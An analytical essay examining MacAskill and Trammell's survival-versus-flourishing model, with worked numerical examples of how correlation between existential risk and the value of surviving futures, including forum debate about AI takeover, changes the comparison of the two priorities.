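F can still be the wrong multiplier for a proportional cut in risk, and the model's main comparison uses it for exactly that.

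### Thirty-six to one

MacAskill and Trammell compare the two factors by scale, neglectedness and tractability, a framework that effective altruists use to choose between problems. They take their definition of scale, the value of solving an extra one percent of a problem, from Owen Cotton-Barratt's talk *Prospecting for Gold* (2016). The problem for survival is the risk of not surviving, 1 − S, and the problem for flourishing is the shortfall from a best feasible future, 1 − F.

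With S at 80% and F at 10%, removing 1% of the risk adds 0.0002 and removing 1% of the shortfall adds 0.0072. The second gain is 36 times the first, the same ratio as for solving each problem completely.

A comparison by percentage points is less lopsided. Adding one point to S gains 0.001, and adding one point to F gains 0.008, or 8 times as much. The proportional ratio is higher because there are 90 points of shortfall to work on and only 20 points of risk, so 1% of the shortfall is 4.5 times as many points as 1% of the risk. In general, the proportional ratio is

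S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

which here is 4 × 9. It grows very fast as S approaches 100% and F approaches zero, as the published estimates show.

| S | F | Ratio for one point added to each | Ratio for an equal share of each problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell consider any ratio from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and lean towards the higher end. Allowing for their uncertainty, they settle on a ratio on the order of 100. Flourishing is more neglected but less tractable, and they guess that these differences roughly cancel, so the overall comparison depends heavily on the scale ratio.

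The estimates of S are fairly conventional. MacAskill's announcement cites a forecast of about 4% for extinction this century from the prediction site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential risk of all kinds. Some readers thought these risk estimates were far too low, given how hard it may be to align advanced AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, MacAskill said that his own figure was a little below the 20% in the example. He also pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on risk being low. If F is 10%, flourishing is the larger problem as long as risk is below 90%, because the ratio in the formula above is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F.

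### Well-run and badly run worlds

After presenting these ratios, MacAskill and Trammell bring in Trammell's earlier argument, reasoning that a world that needed saving is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". Their example has two equally likely states. The table gives their figures and, in the last two columns, products calculated for this report.

| State | Probability | Risk of catastrophe, 1 − s | Value if civilisation survives, f | s × f | (1 − s) × f |
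|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 50% | 2% | 19% | 0.1862 | 0.0038 |
| Badly run | 50% | 38% | 1% | 0.0062 | 0.0038 |
| Average | | 20% | 10% | 0.0962 | 0.0038 |

The averages match the 80% and 10% of the main comparison. Suppose people learn that a catastrophe would have happened without their intervention. The chance of being in a badly run world that faces catastrophe is 50% × 38%, or 19%, and the chance of being in a well-run world that faces one is 50% × 2%, or 1%. The probability that the rescued world is badly run is therefore 19% / 20%, or 95%. Its expected value is 95% × 1% + 5% × 19%, or 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth 1.9% of a best feasible future, about a fifth of the 10% it seemed to be worth.

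One in twenty rescued worlds is well run, but these worlds account for half the value of all the rescues because each is worth 19 times as much as a badly run one.

MacAskill and Trammell don't go beyond the fivefold discount, but their figures also determine the covariance. In the well-run state, survival is 18 points above average and value is 9 points above. In the badly run state, both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.18 × 0.09 = 0.0162. The next table shows how this covariance affects each part of the comparison. The middle column uses the model's definition of F, which gives 0.0962/0.80, or 12.0%, in this example.

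| | Plain averages (F = 10%) | Value given survival (F = 12.0%) | State by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 0.08 | 0.0962 | 0.0962 |
| Gain from removing all risk | 0.02 | 0.0241 | 0.0038 |
| Gain from closing the whole shortfall | 0.72 | 0.7038 | 0.7038 |
| Ratio of the two gains | 36 | 29 | 185 |

The correct ratio in this example is about 185. Replacing the 10% with 12.0%, the value given survival, gives the correct value of the future but moves the ratio further from 185.

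MacAskill and Trammell call the 10% in their example the "unconditional expectation for Flourishing", which is slightly confusing because they defined Flourishing as conditional on survival. The 10% is the unweighted mean of the two states. Under their definition, F is 12.0%, more than six times the 1.9% for a rescued world.

The same ambiguity affects the 36 to 1 comparison. If its 10% is meant to be the value given survival, the values of the two states must be lower than 19% and 1%. Scaling both down by the same factor gives about 15.8% and 0.8%. The future is then worth exactly 0.08, but removing all risk adds only 0.0032, so the ratio is about 228 to 1.

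The correction also changes a comparison MacAskill makes in the series' opening essay. With the main figures, raising the value of the future given survival from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating every threat to survival. In the two-state example, adding less than half a percentage point to the value of both states would be enough.

### What the correction leaves alone

The covariance of 0.0162 reduces the gain from removing all risk by 81% and the gain from closing the shortfall by about 2%. The same amount comes off both gains, so the difference between them, E[s] − E[f], is 0.70 with or without the correction. A correlation between safety and value can make the ratio of the gains very large, but it can't change which problem is larger, at least when solving a problem means solving all of it or the same fraction in every state.

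MacAskill and Trammell say they know of no strong argument that successful work on F should make people expect a lower S, but their own example contains a weak one. A proportional cut in the shortfall does slightly more in badly run worlds, where the shortfall is 99%, than in well-run worlds, where it is 81%. Weighted by where the improvement happens, the average chance of survival is 78.2%, compared with 80% unweighted. The effect is small, as they say, because the shortfall is nearly as large in well-run worlds as in badly run ones, whereas the risk is 19 times as large in badly run worlds.

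The discount is large because risk and value each differ by a factor of 19 between the two states, and MacAskill and Trammell offer these figures only as an illustration. If the values stay at 19% and 1% but the risks are 15% and 25%, a rescued world is worth 7.75% and the ratio is 46. If the risks stay at 2% and 38% but the values are 12% and 8%, a rescued world is worth 8.2% and the ratio is 44. A discount close to fivefold requires large gaps in both risk and value.

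One could reasonably doubt that either gap is so large, or even that it runs in this direction. MacAskill and Trammell mention that more dangerous worlds could have more valuable futures if algorithms can become far more efficient than they are now, though they think the opposite effect is stronger.

### When the discount applies

In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell assume that the chance of averting a catastrophe in each state equals the risk in that state, as it would for a programme that stopped every catastrophe. A programme that stopped the same fraction of catastrophes in both states would give the same 95%, because the fraction cancels out. The fivefold discount therefore applies to programmes that cut risk by the same proportion in both states.

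The paper also makes a broader claim, that raising S by one percentage point is worth only a fifth of what it first appears to be. Whether that is true depends on how the increase is split between the two states. A 5% cut in risk raises survival by 0.1 percentage points in the well-run state and 1.9 in the badly run state, an average of one point, and expected value rises by 0.00019. If survival instead rises by one point in each state, expected value rises by 0.001, as the plain averages imply.

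When the programme has a 1% chance of making the difference in either state, learning that it did make the difference is no evidence of which state the world is in. The probability that the world is badly run therefore stays at 50%, and the rescued world is worth the average 10%. The comparison by percentage points also stays at 8 to 1 in favour of flourishing. With a proportional cut, it becomes about 42 to 1.

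An equal rise is a demanding requirement, though, because one percentage point is half of all the risk in the well-run world and less than 3% of the risk in the badly run one. The programme could produce an equal rise if it deals with a hazard that is equally common in both worlds, as asteroids roughly are. It is hard to see how it could do so for risks that come from bad government, which the example seems to be about.

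The well-run world has only two points of risk to remove, so an equal rise can remove at most two of the 20 points of average risk. Removing those two gains 0.002, more than half of the 0.0038 available from removing all risk. The other 18 points are all in the badly run world, and removing them adds only 0.0018. In this example, someone who wanted to reduce risk would do best to start with whatever still threatens the well-run world, even though catastrophe is unlikely there.

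### When rescue does harm

The SF model assumes that F is positive, "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower S". This assumption doesn't guarantee that a proportional cut in risk is valuable, a problem MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in a footnote. Worlds with high existential risk may also have more threats and a greater danger of astronomical suffering, so averting a catastrophe in them could do harm, as in the harsher version of the nuclear example.

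In their example, it wouldn't take much. Let v be the value of the badly run world. The gain from removing all risk is

0.5 × (0.02 × 0.19 + 0.38 × v) = 0.0019 + 0.19v

which is zero when v is −1%. If badly run worlds are as bad as the original example made them good, the harm of saving them exactly cancels the benefit of saving the well-run ones. Below −1%, any proportional cut in risk does harm.

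F only reaches zero when v is about −30%. Between −1% and −30%, the assumption that F is positive holds, but proportional cuts in risk are harmful. At a v of −2%, for example, the future is worth 0.0869 and F is about 10.9%, so raising S is valuable by the model's test. Yet removing all risk would lower the value of the future to 0.085.

An equal rise in survival is much more robust. It is worth having as long as the unweighted mean is positive, which only requires v to be above −19%.

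This possibility came up again in the comments on MacAskill's announcement. One reader wrote that survival is good only if the resulting future is good, which is uncertain if, for example, people create vast numbers of digital minds to use them. To that reader, promoting flourishing seemed more robust. MacAskill agreed and added that rescued worlds are more likely than others to have negative futures. Another reader replied that particular attempts to promote flourishing may not be robust. For example, giving digital minds rights could protect them but could also leave humans outnumbered and without power.

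The threshold is as close to zero as −1% because only 2% of well-run worlds face catastrophe, which leaves few good futures to save. If that risk were 10%, a badly run world would have to be worth less than −5% before proportional cuts in risk did harm.

### The published ratios with the correction

None of the ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 includes the discount for rescued worlds. MacAskill and Trammell give their overall estimate of 100 before they introduce the discount and don't revise it afterwards. The opening essay gives the ratios of 36, 361 and 9,801, then says that the value of increasing survival is lower than it appears, without quantifying the difference. MacAskill's 2026 repost of the *Supplement* has the same figures. In reply to a reader, MacAskill called the point "a bit of a throwaway argument in the series, but potentially Big if true".

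Including it would require an estimate of how much worse rescued worlds are, and the example gives the only one available. For illustration only, the next table applies the example's discount to every row. The calculations assume that each published F is an unweighted mean and that a rescued world is worth 19% of that mean.

| S | F | Published ratio | Ratio with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 5.5 |
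| 80% | 10% | 36 | 185 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | about 1,900 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | about 52,000 |

In the lower three rows, the ratio rises a little more than fivefold. In the top row it rises less than threefold, because the covariance there would have to be 0.14, which reduces the gain from closing the shortfall by 44% and the gain from removing risk by 81%. People who think that survival is uncertain and that surviving futures are fairly good therefore need to correct both gains in the published ratio, rather than multiply the ratio by five.

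## Is a rescued world worse than average? The dispute over AI takeover

MacAskill and Trammell's fivefold discount assumes that dangerous worlds tend to be worse. If they tend to be better, the covariance is negative, and preventing a catastrophe is worth more than an estimate based on the average future. In August 2025, readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued about which is true, mostly with AI takeover in mind. The sign of the covariance is harder to determine for AI takeover than for nuclear war, because a takeover could result from bad government, fierce competition, or a technical problem that proved hard, and these causes have different implications for how well a rescued world would go.

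The argument has attracted little attention since. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced a week of discussion about the essay series on the Effective Altruism Forum, but none of the questions to Moorhouse in that week's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* were about the argument.

### Why a rescued world might be worse

In the opening essay of the series, MacAskill writes that a world in need of saving is more likely to be "uncoordinated, poorly directed, or vulnerable in the long run". Each of these traits could lower both the chance of survival and the value of surviving. If governments and AI companies can't agree to slow down when their systems become dangerous, they probably can't agree on how to treat digital minds or divide up other star systems either.

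MacAskill makes another claim that supports this argument in his announcement of the series. Most people badly want to avoid dying or losing all power within their lifetimes, so he thinks existential risk can be high only if rationality fails in some major way. For example, the people in control of superintelligent AI would have to be deluded about the danger or willing to gamble their lives for a little more power. A civilisation that fails this badly at protecting itself seems unlikely to be much better at looking after people thousands of years from now.

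Two readers doubted that we can infer so much from high risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that major failures of rationality are normal wherever success requires foresight, and that a group can fail even if most of its members are rational. David Mathers compared AI development to a tragedy of the commons. A company that holds back seldom stops its rivals from going ahead, so a single leading company that is too optimistic about safety may endanger everyone.

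Both replies weaken the inference that a world at high risk will have a bad future if it survives. If nearly all worlds share a failing, it cannot distinguish dangerous worlds from safe ones, and one company's recklessness is better evidence about that company than about humanity. Still, a world that could not restrain the company has weak institutions, and it may soon need strong ones again.

### Competition

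A reader called Larks argued that competition could make the covariance negative. In Larks's view, competition between scientists, companies and countries has been one of the most positive forces in human development, but it also drives AI risk. A world under a single all-powerful authority would therefore be more likely to survive but would flourish less. The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* fits this pattern.

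Mathers objected that the successes of capitalism also depend on coordination, within firms and through the rule of law. Larks answered that the dispute was about competition between large groups, and that nobody denied the value of coordination within them. Larks's point was that the features that make a world dangerous may also make it good.

MacAskill accepted much of the history but doubted that it tells us much about the future. He gave several reasons:

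- Liberal societies pulled ahead partly because they were good at science and economic growth. Once advanced AI has made the main discoveries, that advantage will no longer distinguish one society from another.
- Extra resources now bring a person rapidly diminishing benefits, so there is a lot to gain from sharing and trade. This may not hold for the resources of whole galaxies.
- Liberal institutions keep the peace among people with very different aims. In future, people may be able to design beings whose aims don't conflict, and may find other ways to prevent conflict.
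- People fear autocracy because the wrong person might be in charge. But if value rises in proportion to resources, some real chance of a near-best future can be worth more than a guarantee of a merely acceptable one.

He added that centralisation looks even better if the value of the future is the product of how well things go in several respects. This is another covariance argument. Suppose that five things must all go right for the future to be worth anything, and that each has a 50% chance. If five independent groups each decide one, the chance that all five go right is about 3%. If one ruler decides all five and gets either everything right or everything wrong, the chance is 50%. Each thing is equally likely to go right in both cases, but under one ruler the successes occur together.

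MacAskill said he felt "really torn" about centralisation and shared the presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies. His reply removes one reason to expect competitive worlds to have better futures, but it does not show that they have worse ones. If the reply succeeds completely, centralised worlds are both safer and better, so the covariance is positive.

Larks's argument for a negative covariance also assumes that the competition that makes takeover likely will keep shaping society after the danger has passed. A race to build advanced AI might instead end with one company or government in control of everything, in which case society would have run the risks of competition and then lost its benefits.

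### Technical difficulty

Ben West suggested that the covariance might be close to zero. His estimate of the risk depends largely on how hard it is to align AI (make it pursue the goals its developers intend) and on the likelihood of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve the software of their successors. West thought these questions had little to do with how likely a flourishing future is, and that the relationship might even be the reverse, as Larks had argued. If risk depended only on such technical facts, a world rescued from AI takeover would be worth about the average, like one rescued from an asteroid.

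The risk of AI takeover probably depends on institutional effort as well as technical facts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk at 7% under the plan with the most institutional support and 75% when there is almost no dedicated effort to prevent takeover. If these two situations were equally likely, 91% of takeovers would occur in the one with almost no effort. But the estimates cover only how likely a takeover is, not how good the future would be without one. For example, a dictatorship might work very hard to keep control of its AI systems and still have a terrible future.

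MacAskill replied to West that the relevant worlds are those where somebody's action reduced the risk. Alignment cannot be impossibly difficult in such a world, because the action worked. It must also be a world where nobody else would have achieved the same reduction. MacAskill thought it would probably be "a pretty messed up world", since people in a better one would already have solved the problem.

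The next table uses illustrative figures to show how this could be right even if West is right about technical difficulty. Well-run and badly run worlds are equally likely at every level of difficulty, and their futures are worth 16% and 4% of a best feasible future, respectively.

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | Survives | Survives |
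| Moderate | 20% | Survives | Survives only with the safety programme |
| Impossible | 10% | AI takes over | AI takes over |

Without the programme, the risk of takeover is 20%. Half of that risk comes from worlds where alignment is impossible, whose futures would have been worth 10% on average. The other half comes from badly run worlds where alignment is moderately difficult, whose futures would be worth 4%. The risk-weighted mean value is therefore 7%, but the programme can save only the badly run worlds, so the worlds it rescues are worth 4%. Counting only worlds where the programme was both necessary and successful gives a larger discount here than weighting by risk alone.

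The size of this discount depends on how reliably well-run worlds solve the problem without help. A world might lack an important research idea because nobody cared about safety, or because the idea was very hard to find. A rescued world is worth 8% if well-run worlds miss the idea half as often as badly run ones, and the full 10% if they miss it equally often. MacAskill's reply therefore applies more strongly to persuading a company to take an obvious precaution than to making an unexpected discovery.

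MacAskill applies the requirement that a rescue succeed only to technical difficulty, but it also excludes some of the worst-governed worlds, because a safety technique can save only a world where AI companies are willing to use it. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of world, worth 18%, 10% and 2%. In the best kind, people solve alignment without the programme, and in the middle kind they solve it with the programme's help. In the worst kind, AI companies ignore the programme and humanity loses control to AI. The risk-weighted mean is 6%, but a rescued world is worth 10%, exactly the average of all three kinds.

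MacAskill made a related suggestion in a reply to the researcher Carl Shulman, reproduced in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*. They were discussing futures whose value is the product of several factors, and he proposed acting in worlds where society has already got all but one of those factors right. If safety from AI takeover were the only missing factor, the rescued world would be excellent. Anyone who expects a messed-up world instead must think that failures usually occur together.

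The discount also applies only if people learn something new about their world from the need for a rescue. Anyone can see roughly how much effort companies and governments put into AI safety today. In the table's example, someone who has already concluded from this that the world is badly run would value both the average future and the rescued one at 4%. They would learn nothing new from the need for a rescue, so they should not lower their estimate a second time.

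### Algorithmic efficiency

The supplement that Forethought published with the series contains an argument against its own conclusion. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI systems could become dangerous sooner and more suddenly, which makes takeover more likely. But a civilisation that kept control could create more value with each unit of computation. Dangerous worlds would then be more valuable if they avoided takeover, even if they were no better governed.

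Suppose that high and low efficiency are equally likely, with the following illustrative values.

| Best possible algorithms | Chance of survival, s | Value if civilisation survives, f | s × f | (1 − s) × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly efficient | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.112 | 0.048 |
| Less efficient | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

The covariance is −0.1 × 0.06 = −0.006. Removing all risk therefore adds 0.026, compared with 0.020 from multiplying the averages, and closing the whole shortfall in value adds 0.726, compared with 0.720. The second gain is about 28 times the first, down from 36 times when the averages are multiplied. Three quarters of takeovers would happen in the high-efficiency state, so a rescued world is worth 13%, above the average of 10%.

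This is a much smaller adjustment than MacAskill and Trammell's fivefold discount, even though the states differ fourfold in value and threefold in risk. With two equally likely states, an average value of 10% and no negative futures, neither state can be worth more than 20%. A negative covariance can therefore at most double the value of a rescue, while a positive one can reduce it almost to nothing. The increase could be much larger only if a rare state had a very valuable future.

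The ratio of 28 also assumes that both worlds could reach 100%. MacAskill and Trammell measure every future against one fixed benchmark, and a low-efficiency world might be physically unable to reach it. If its computers can produce only a quarter as much value, the most it can achieve is 25%. Improving its future as far as possible would then add 21 percentage points, rather than 96. Bringing each world up to its own maximum would add about 0.39 on average, and the ratio would fall to about 15. On these figures, both worlds achieve 16% of what is possible for them, so if each were scored against its own best future, they would be equally good and the covariance would disappear.

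MacAskill and Trammell think the argument from bad government is stronger, mainly because they are unsure how closely efficiency is related to either risk or value, but they call this "debatable". Another reason for caution about the efficiency argument is that efficient algorithms could also produce more suffering per unit of computation, so they make a future more valuable only if it would have been good anyway.

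Both arguments could be right. If government and efficiency are independent and their effects on survival and value are additive, the covariances they produce also add. Suppose good government raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points above average and bad government lowers it by the same amount. To outweigh the efficiency effect in the table, good government would also have to raise value by more than 6 percentage points, and bad government would have to lower it by as much. Whether the total covariance is positive therefore depends on how much government affects both risk and the value of the future.

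### Lasting security

JackM, the reader who had objected that surviving this century is not enough, argued that what matters is existential security, a lasting reduction of existential risk to a very low level. JackM thought this would take a lot of coordination, so a world that achieved it should be more likely to flourish than a world that had merely avoided one disaster.

If well-coordinated worlds are both more secure and better, the covariance between long-term safety and value is positive, as MacAskill supposed. This is a good reason to expect secure worlds to be better than average, but it doesn't make a single rescue more valuable. On the same assumption, a badly coordinated world that narrowly escapes takeover is less likely to reach security.

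An extension of MacAskill and Trammell's example shows this. Their well-run and badly run worlds are worth 19% and 1%, and 95% of the worlds rescued by a proportional cut in risk are badly run. Suppose that 80% of well-run worlds and only 10% of badly run ones reach security, and the rest eventually lose all their value. Rescued worlds that reach security are worth about 6.3% on average, much more than the 1.9% average for all rescued worlds before the extension. But only 13.5% of rescued worlds reach security, compared with 45% of all worlds, so a rescued world is worth about a ninth as much as an average one, instead of a fifth as in the original example.

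JackM also gave a counterexample to the link between security and flourishing. An authoritarian government could make a world secure through mass surveillance, and that world might be a bad one to live in. If secure worlds that rely on surveillance are worth 1% and those that rely on willing cooperation are worth 19%, secure worlds are better than the 10% average only if more than half of them rely on cooperation. JackM concluded that people should seek safety in a way that leaves options open. This resembles MacAskill's idea of "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

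Civilisation might also become secure by means that require little wisdom. A reader, Arepo, argued that spreading to other planets and stars would protect civilisation better than trying to make people wiser. If two settlements each had an independent 0.2% chance of destruction per year, and each could immediately rebuild the other, they would have about a 67% chance of lasting 100,000 years. A single settlement would have almost no chance. Security reached this way would be weak evidence of good government. It would also do little to prevent AI takeover, since a hostile AI that could travel between settlements would threaten all of them at once.

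With AI, averting one disaster may be enough to protect humanity from later ones. Michael Dickens wrote that people often assume an AI that humanity survives could work out how to provide existential safety, and he thought this was probably correct. But by surviving AI he meant preventing a permanent dictatorship as well as aligning the systems. Doing both would demand a lot of a world's institutions, so a world that managed it should be better than one that had only avoided takeover.

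### Resilience

These arguments all concern what a rescue reveals about a world. Some actions, such as building resilience to global catastrophes, also change the world's future. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after such catastrophes, wrote in the same thread that he had thought since about 2018 that the main long-term benefit of resilience was a better future, rather than a lower chance of extinction. He expected resilience to make global totalitarianism less likely and to improve the values people put into AI.

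MacAskill agreed that preventing catastrophes could have this kind of benefit. A nuclear war would destroy or damage many leading democracies in North America and Europe, so the world afterwards would be less democratic even if humanity survived. He added that today's world is probably more democratic than most worlds that could have arisen, so a rebuilt world might not become as democratic again. His collected essays therefore list preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to steer civilisation's trajectory. But he wanted a fuller argument for resilience, which would help only after a catastrophe had begun.

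Denkenberger argued that scarcity makes people fight. After a nuclear war, countries might ban trade and fight over food. If they knew in advance that they could feed everyone by cooperating, they would be more likely to cooperate. Similarly, vehicles that run on wood gas could generate electricity while industry recovered, and better ventilation and air filtration could limit a pandemic. He thought that if fewer people killed each other over resources, the survivors would have better values when they made lasting decisions about government and AI.

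Suppose a nuclear war leaves civilisation with a 90% chance of long-term survival and a future worth 6% if it survives. A resilience programme raises these to 92% and 8%. The expected value of the future rises from 0.054 to 0.0736, a gain of 0.0196. Of this, 0.0012 comes from the higher chance of survival at the original value, 0.018 from better futures in worlds that would have survived anyway, and 0.0004 from the two improvements together. An analyst who counted only the higher chance of survival at the original value would underestimate the programme's benefit by a factor of about 16.

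The correlation between danger and value hardly affects this result, because improving a bad world can be worth a lot even if rescuing it is worth little. If worlds that suffer nuclear wars have futures worth only 3%, and the programme still improves them by two percentage points, the gain falls from 0.0196 to 0.019.

The estimate is much more sensitive to whether resilience improves values. Denkenberger said he was very uncertain whether a civilisation that collapsed and recovered would have better or worse values than ours. He thought ours were good compared with the alternatives, so avoiding collapse should help. If the programme instead preserved a government that made the future about 0.13 percentage points worse, the harm would cancel the benefit of the extra survival.

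In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued for pausing AI development immediately, partly to give people time to improve AI's moral reasoning and make morally motivated systems safer. A respondent thought an international pause two years later would do more good, perhaps ten times as much, because AI could then help with the research. Either pause could change both factors by reducing the risk of takeover and improving the future that follows. An international pause would also require governments to cooperate, so the worlds it rescued would probably be better coordinated than most worlds in danger.

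## Models that add up the centuries: Sittler, Thorstad and Rethink Priorities

So far, f has been a single number covering everything that follows survival. Some models instead build it up period by period, multiplying the chance that civilisation reaches each period by the value it realises in that period, then adding up the results. In such a model, a dangerous world can have a future of little value because that future is short, even if its people are as happy and well governed as those in safer worlds.

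This link between safety and value can be much stronger than a link through government or psychology, because some futures may last thousands of times longer than others. But it creates a covariance only if the level of risk is uncertain and tends to persist from one century to the next. The best-known models fix the level of risk in advance, so they leave out this covariance.

### Sittler's three factors

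Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the value of the future as

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

where the sum runs over all future periods. P(t) is the probability of reaching period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and Q(t) is the average moral value of their lives during that period. N and Q are both conditional on reaching the period. The formula separates outcomes that the phrase "existential risk" lumps together. Extinction lowers P, a failure to spread into space lowers N, and a permanent repressive regime lowers Q.

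Sittler states two independence assumptions. The first is that the population at any time before extinction doesn't depend on when extinction will come. The second is that population and quality of life are independent across possible worlds.

Because N is conditional on survival, P × N gives the correct expected population even if the first assumption is false, just as S × F gives the correct total in the SF model. The assumption matters when P changes, because anyone who raises P without changing N assumes that the worlds they save will be as populous as the worlds that would have survived anyway.

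Sittler thinks the first assumption is roughly true, with one clear exception. If people settle many star systems, a disaster in one may not reach the others, so large populations would face low risk. The future would then be worth more than the formula implies.

The second assumption fails if technology both supports larger populations and makes life better. Suppose a high-technology world has ten times the population of a low-technology one and twice the quality of life, and the two are equally likely. If the low-technology world's population and quality are both set at 1, the average of population times quality is 10.5, but multiplying the two averages gives 5.5 × 1.5 = 8.25.

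Sittler adds that this link depends on most future beings having access to the technology. He worries about powerless beings, such as farmed animals today, whose lives may be bad however advanced their society is. If the larger population in the example had an average quality of −0.5, multiplying the averages would give about 1.4 when the true value is −2, which would make a harmful future look good.

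Read literally, the second assumption also rules out any link between survival and quality, because N falls to zero at extinction. Trammell wrote about this link ten months later, but Sittler discusses only the link through technology. He says that dropping the assumptions would make the model too complex for neat formulas, and suggests a computer simulation instead.

### The trivial model

Sittler contrasts his formula with one he says people often use informally to argue for reducing extinction risk. Following Toby Ord, he calls it the trivial model:

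V = (1 − R)A

R is the total risk of extinction and A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential. If A is the same in every state of the world, the formula is exact, since a constant can't covary with anything. If A is an average over better and worse futures, the formula, like any other product of averages, leaves out any covariance between survival and the value of survival.

Sittler himself objects that the model assigns no value to partial success, such as a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out, and that nobody has a good grasp of R or A. He also warns against treating R as the risk this century. If the risk is 20% in every century, the chance of lasting even fifty centuries is about 1 in 70,000, so removing this century's risk does little to secure a very long future. A summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* lists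 a similar error, counting an action as reducing cumulative risk when it could plausibly reduce only near-term risk.

### One century, whatever the risk

The philosopher David Thorstad uses a simpler model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He attributes it to Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski, the name Sittler now uses. In comments on the forum post of the same title, Adamczewski says that the model is really Ord's and that a short version appears in an appendix to Ord's book *The Precipice*.

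The Simple Model, as Thorstad calls it, assumes that every century has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction k and doesn't affect later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by kr. A civilisation that does survive can expect 1/r centuries of value, including this one. The gain is therefore

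kr × v/r = kv

Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) concludes that a high estimate of existential risk does not make reducing it astronomically valuable, although many people believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is that valuable.

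In the notation of the earlier examples, s is 1 − r and f, measured in centuries rather than as a share of the best feasible future, is 1/r. Safer worlds have longer futures, but Thorstad's model has a single, known r, so there is only one state of the world and no covariance between s and f.

### When the risk is unknown

Suppose instead that the risk per century is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability, and never changes. These figures are illustrative.

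| Risk per century | Probability | Chance of surviving this century, s | Value given survival, f (centuries) | s × f | (1 − s) × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.895 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the averages gives a value for the future of 0.895 × 52.5, or 47.0 centuries. This is too low by the covariance of 4.5 centuries, an error of about 9%. The same method gives a gain from removing this century's risk of 0.105 × 52.5, or 5.5 centuries. The true gain is 1 century, because it is 1 century in each state.

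The shortcut is wrong because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. Twenty out of 21 catastrophes this century would happen in the dangerous world, where preventing one adds only five centuries on average. Across both worlds, preventing a catastrophe adds 9.5 centuries on average, less than a fifth of the unweighted mean.

This affects comparisons with other projects. Making every future century 2% better would add about one century of value, as much as eliminating this century's risk would. By the shortcut, matching that would take an improvement of nearly 12%.

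One could also average the two risks first and put the result, 10.5%, into the Simple Model. The model then gives the correct gain of one century but gives a value of only 8.5 centuries for the future, instead of 51.5. The gain is correct because it doesn't depend on r, which is true only if every century has the same value.

Thorstad also considers futures in which value grows in proportion either to the number of centuries from now (linear growth) or to its square (quadratic growth). The next table applies his formulas to the two-state example and gives the gain from removing this century's risk as a multiple of the present century's value.

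| Method | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk × average value given survival | 5.5 | 526 | about 104,500 |
| Model run at the average risk of 10.5% | 1 | 9.5 | 172 |
| State by state | 1 | 52.5 | about 9,970 |

When value grows over time, both shortcuts are inaccurate. Multiplying the averages overstates the result about tenfold, while running the model at the average risk gives a result 58 times too low under quadratic growth. The second error matters for Thorstad's argument. He finds that a confident pessimist should place a modest value on reducing risk even if value grows quadratically. Someone whose average estimate is also fairly pessimistic, but who thinks the risk could well be 1%, should value reducing it far more.

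Thorstad shows that reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. In the two-state example, a reduction of one percentage point in both states is worth 0.525 centuries, compared with 0.095 if the risk is known to be 10.5%. Uncertainty about the risk therefore raises the value of a fixed percentage-point reduction, but not of a proportional one.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from a similar uncertainty. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. The critique argues that giving both estimates equal weight greatly increases the value of addressing any particular existential risk. If every year is equally valuable, the future is worth an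 expected 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of that rate, for an average of 5,500. The critique is right about a hazard that is the same size under both estimates, since removing it is worth 5.5 times as much as it would be at Stern's rate alone. But removing a tenth of this year's total risk is worth a tenth of a year under either estimate.

### Why persistence matters

Uncertainty about this century's risk is not enough to produce the covariance. Suppose this century's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the risk shared by all later centuries is also equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and the two are independent. This century's risk is then no evidence of how long the future will be if we survive it. Multiplying the average risk by the average length of the future given survival correctly shows that removing this century's risk is worth 5.5 centuries. The gain falls to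 3.3 centuries if later risk matches this century's 75% of the time, and to 1 century if it always matches. MacAskill and Trammell leave out this effect by assuming that later survival is equally likely whatever people do now.

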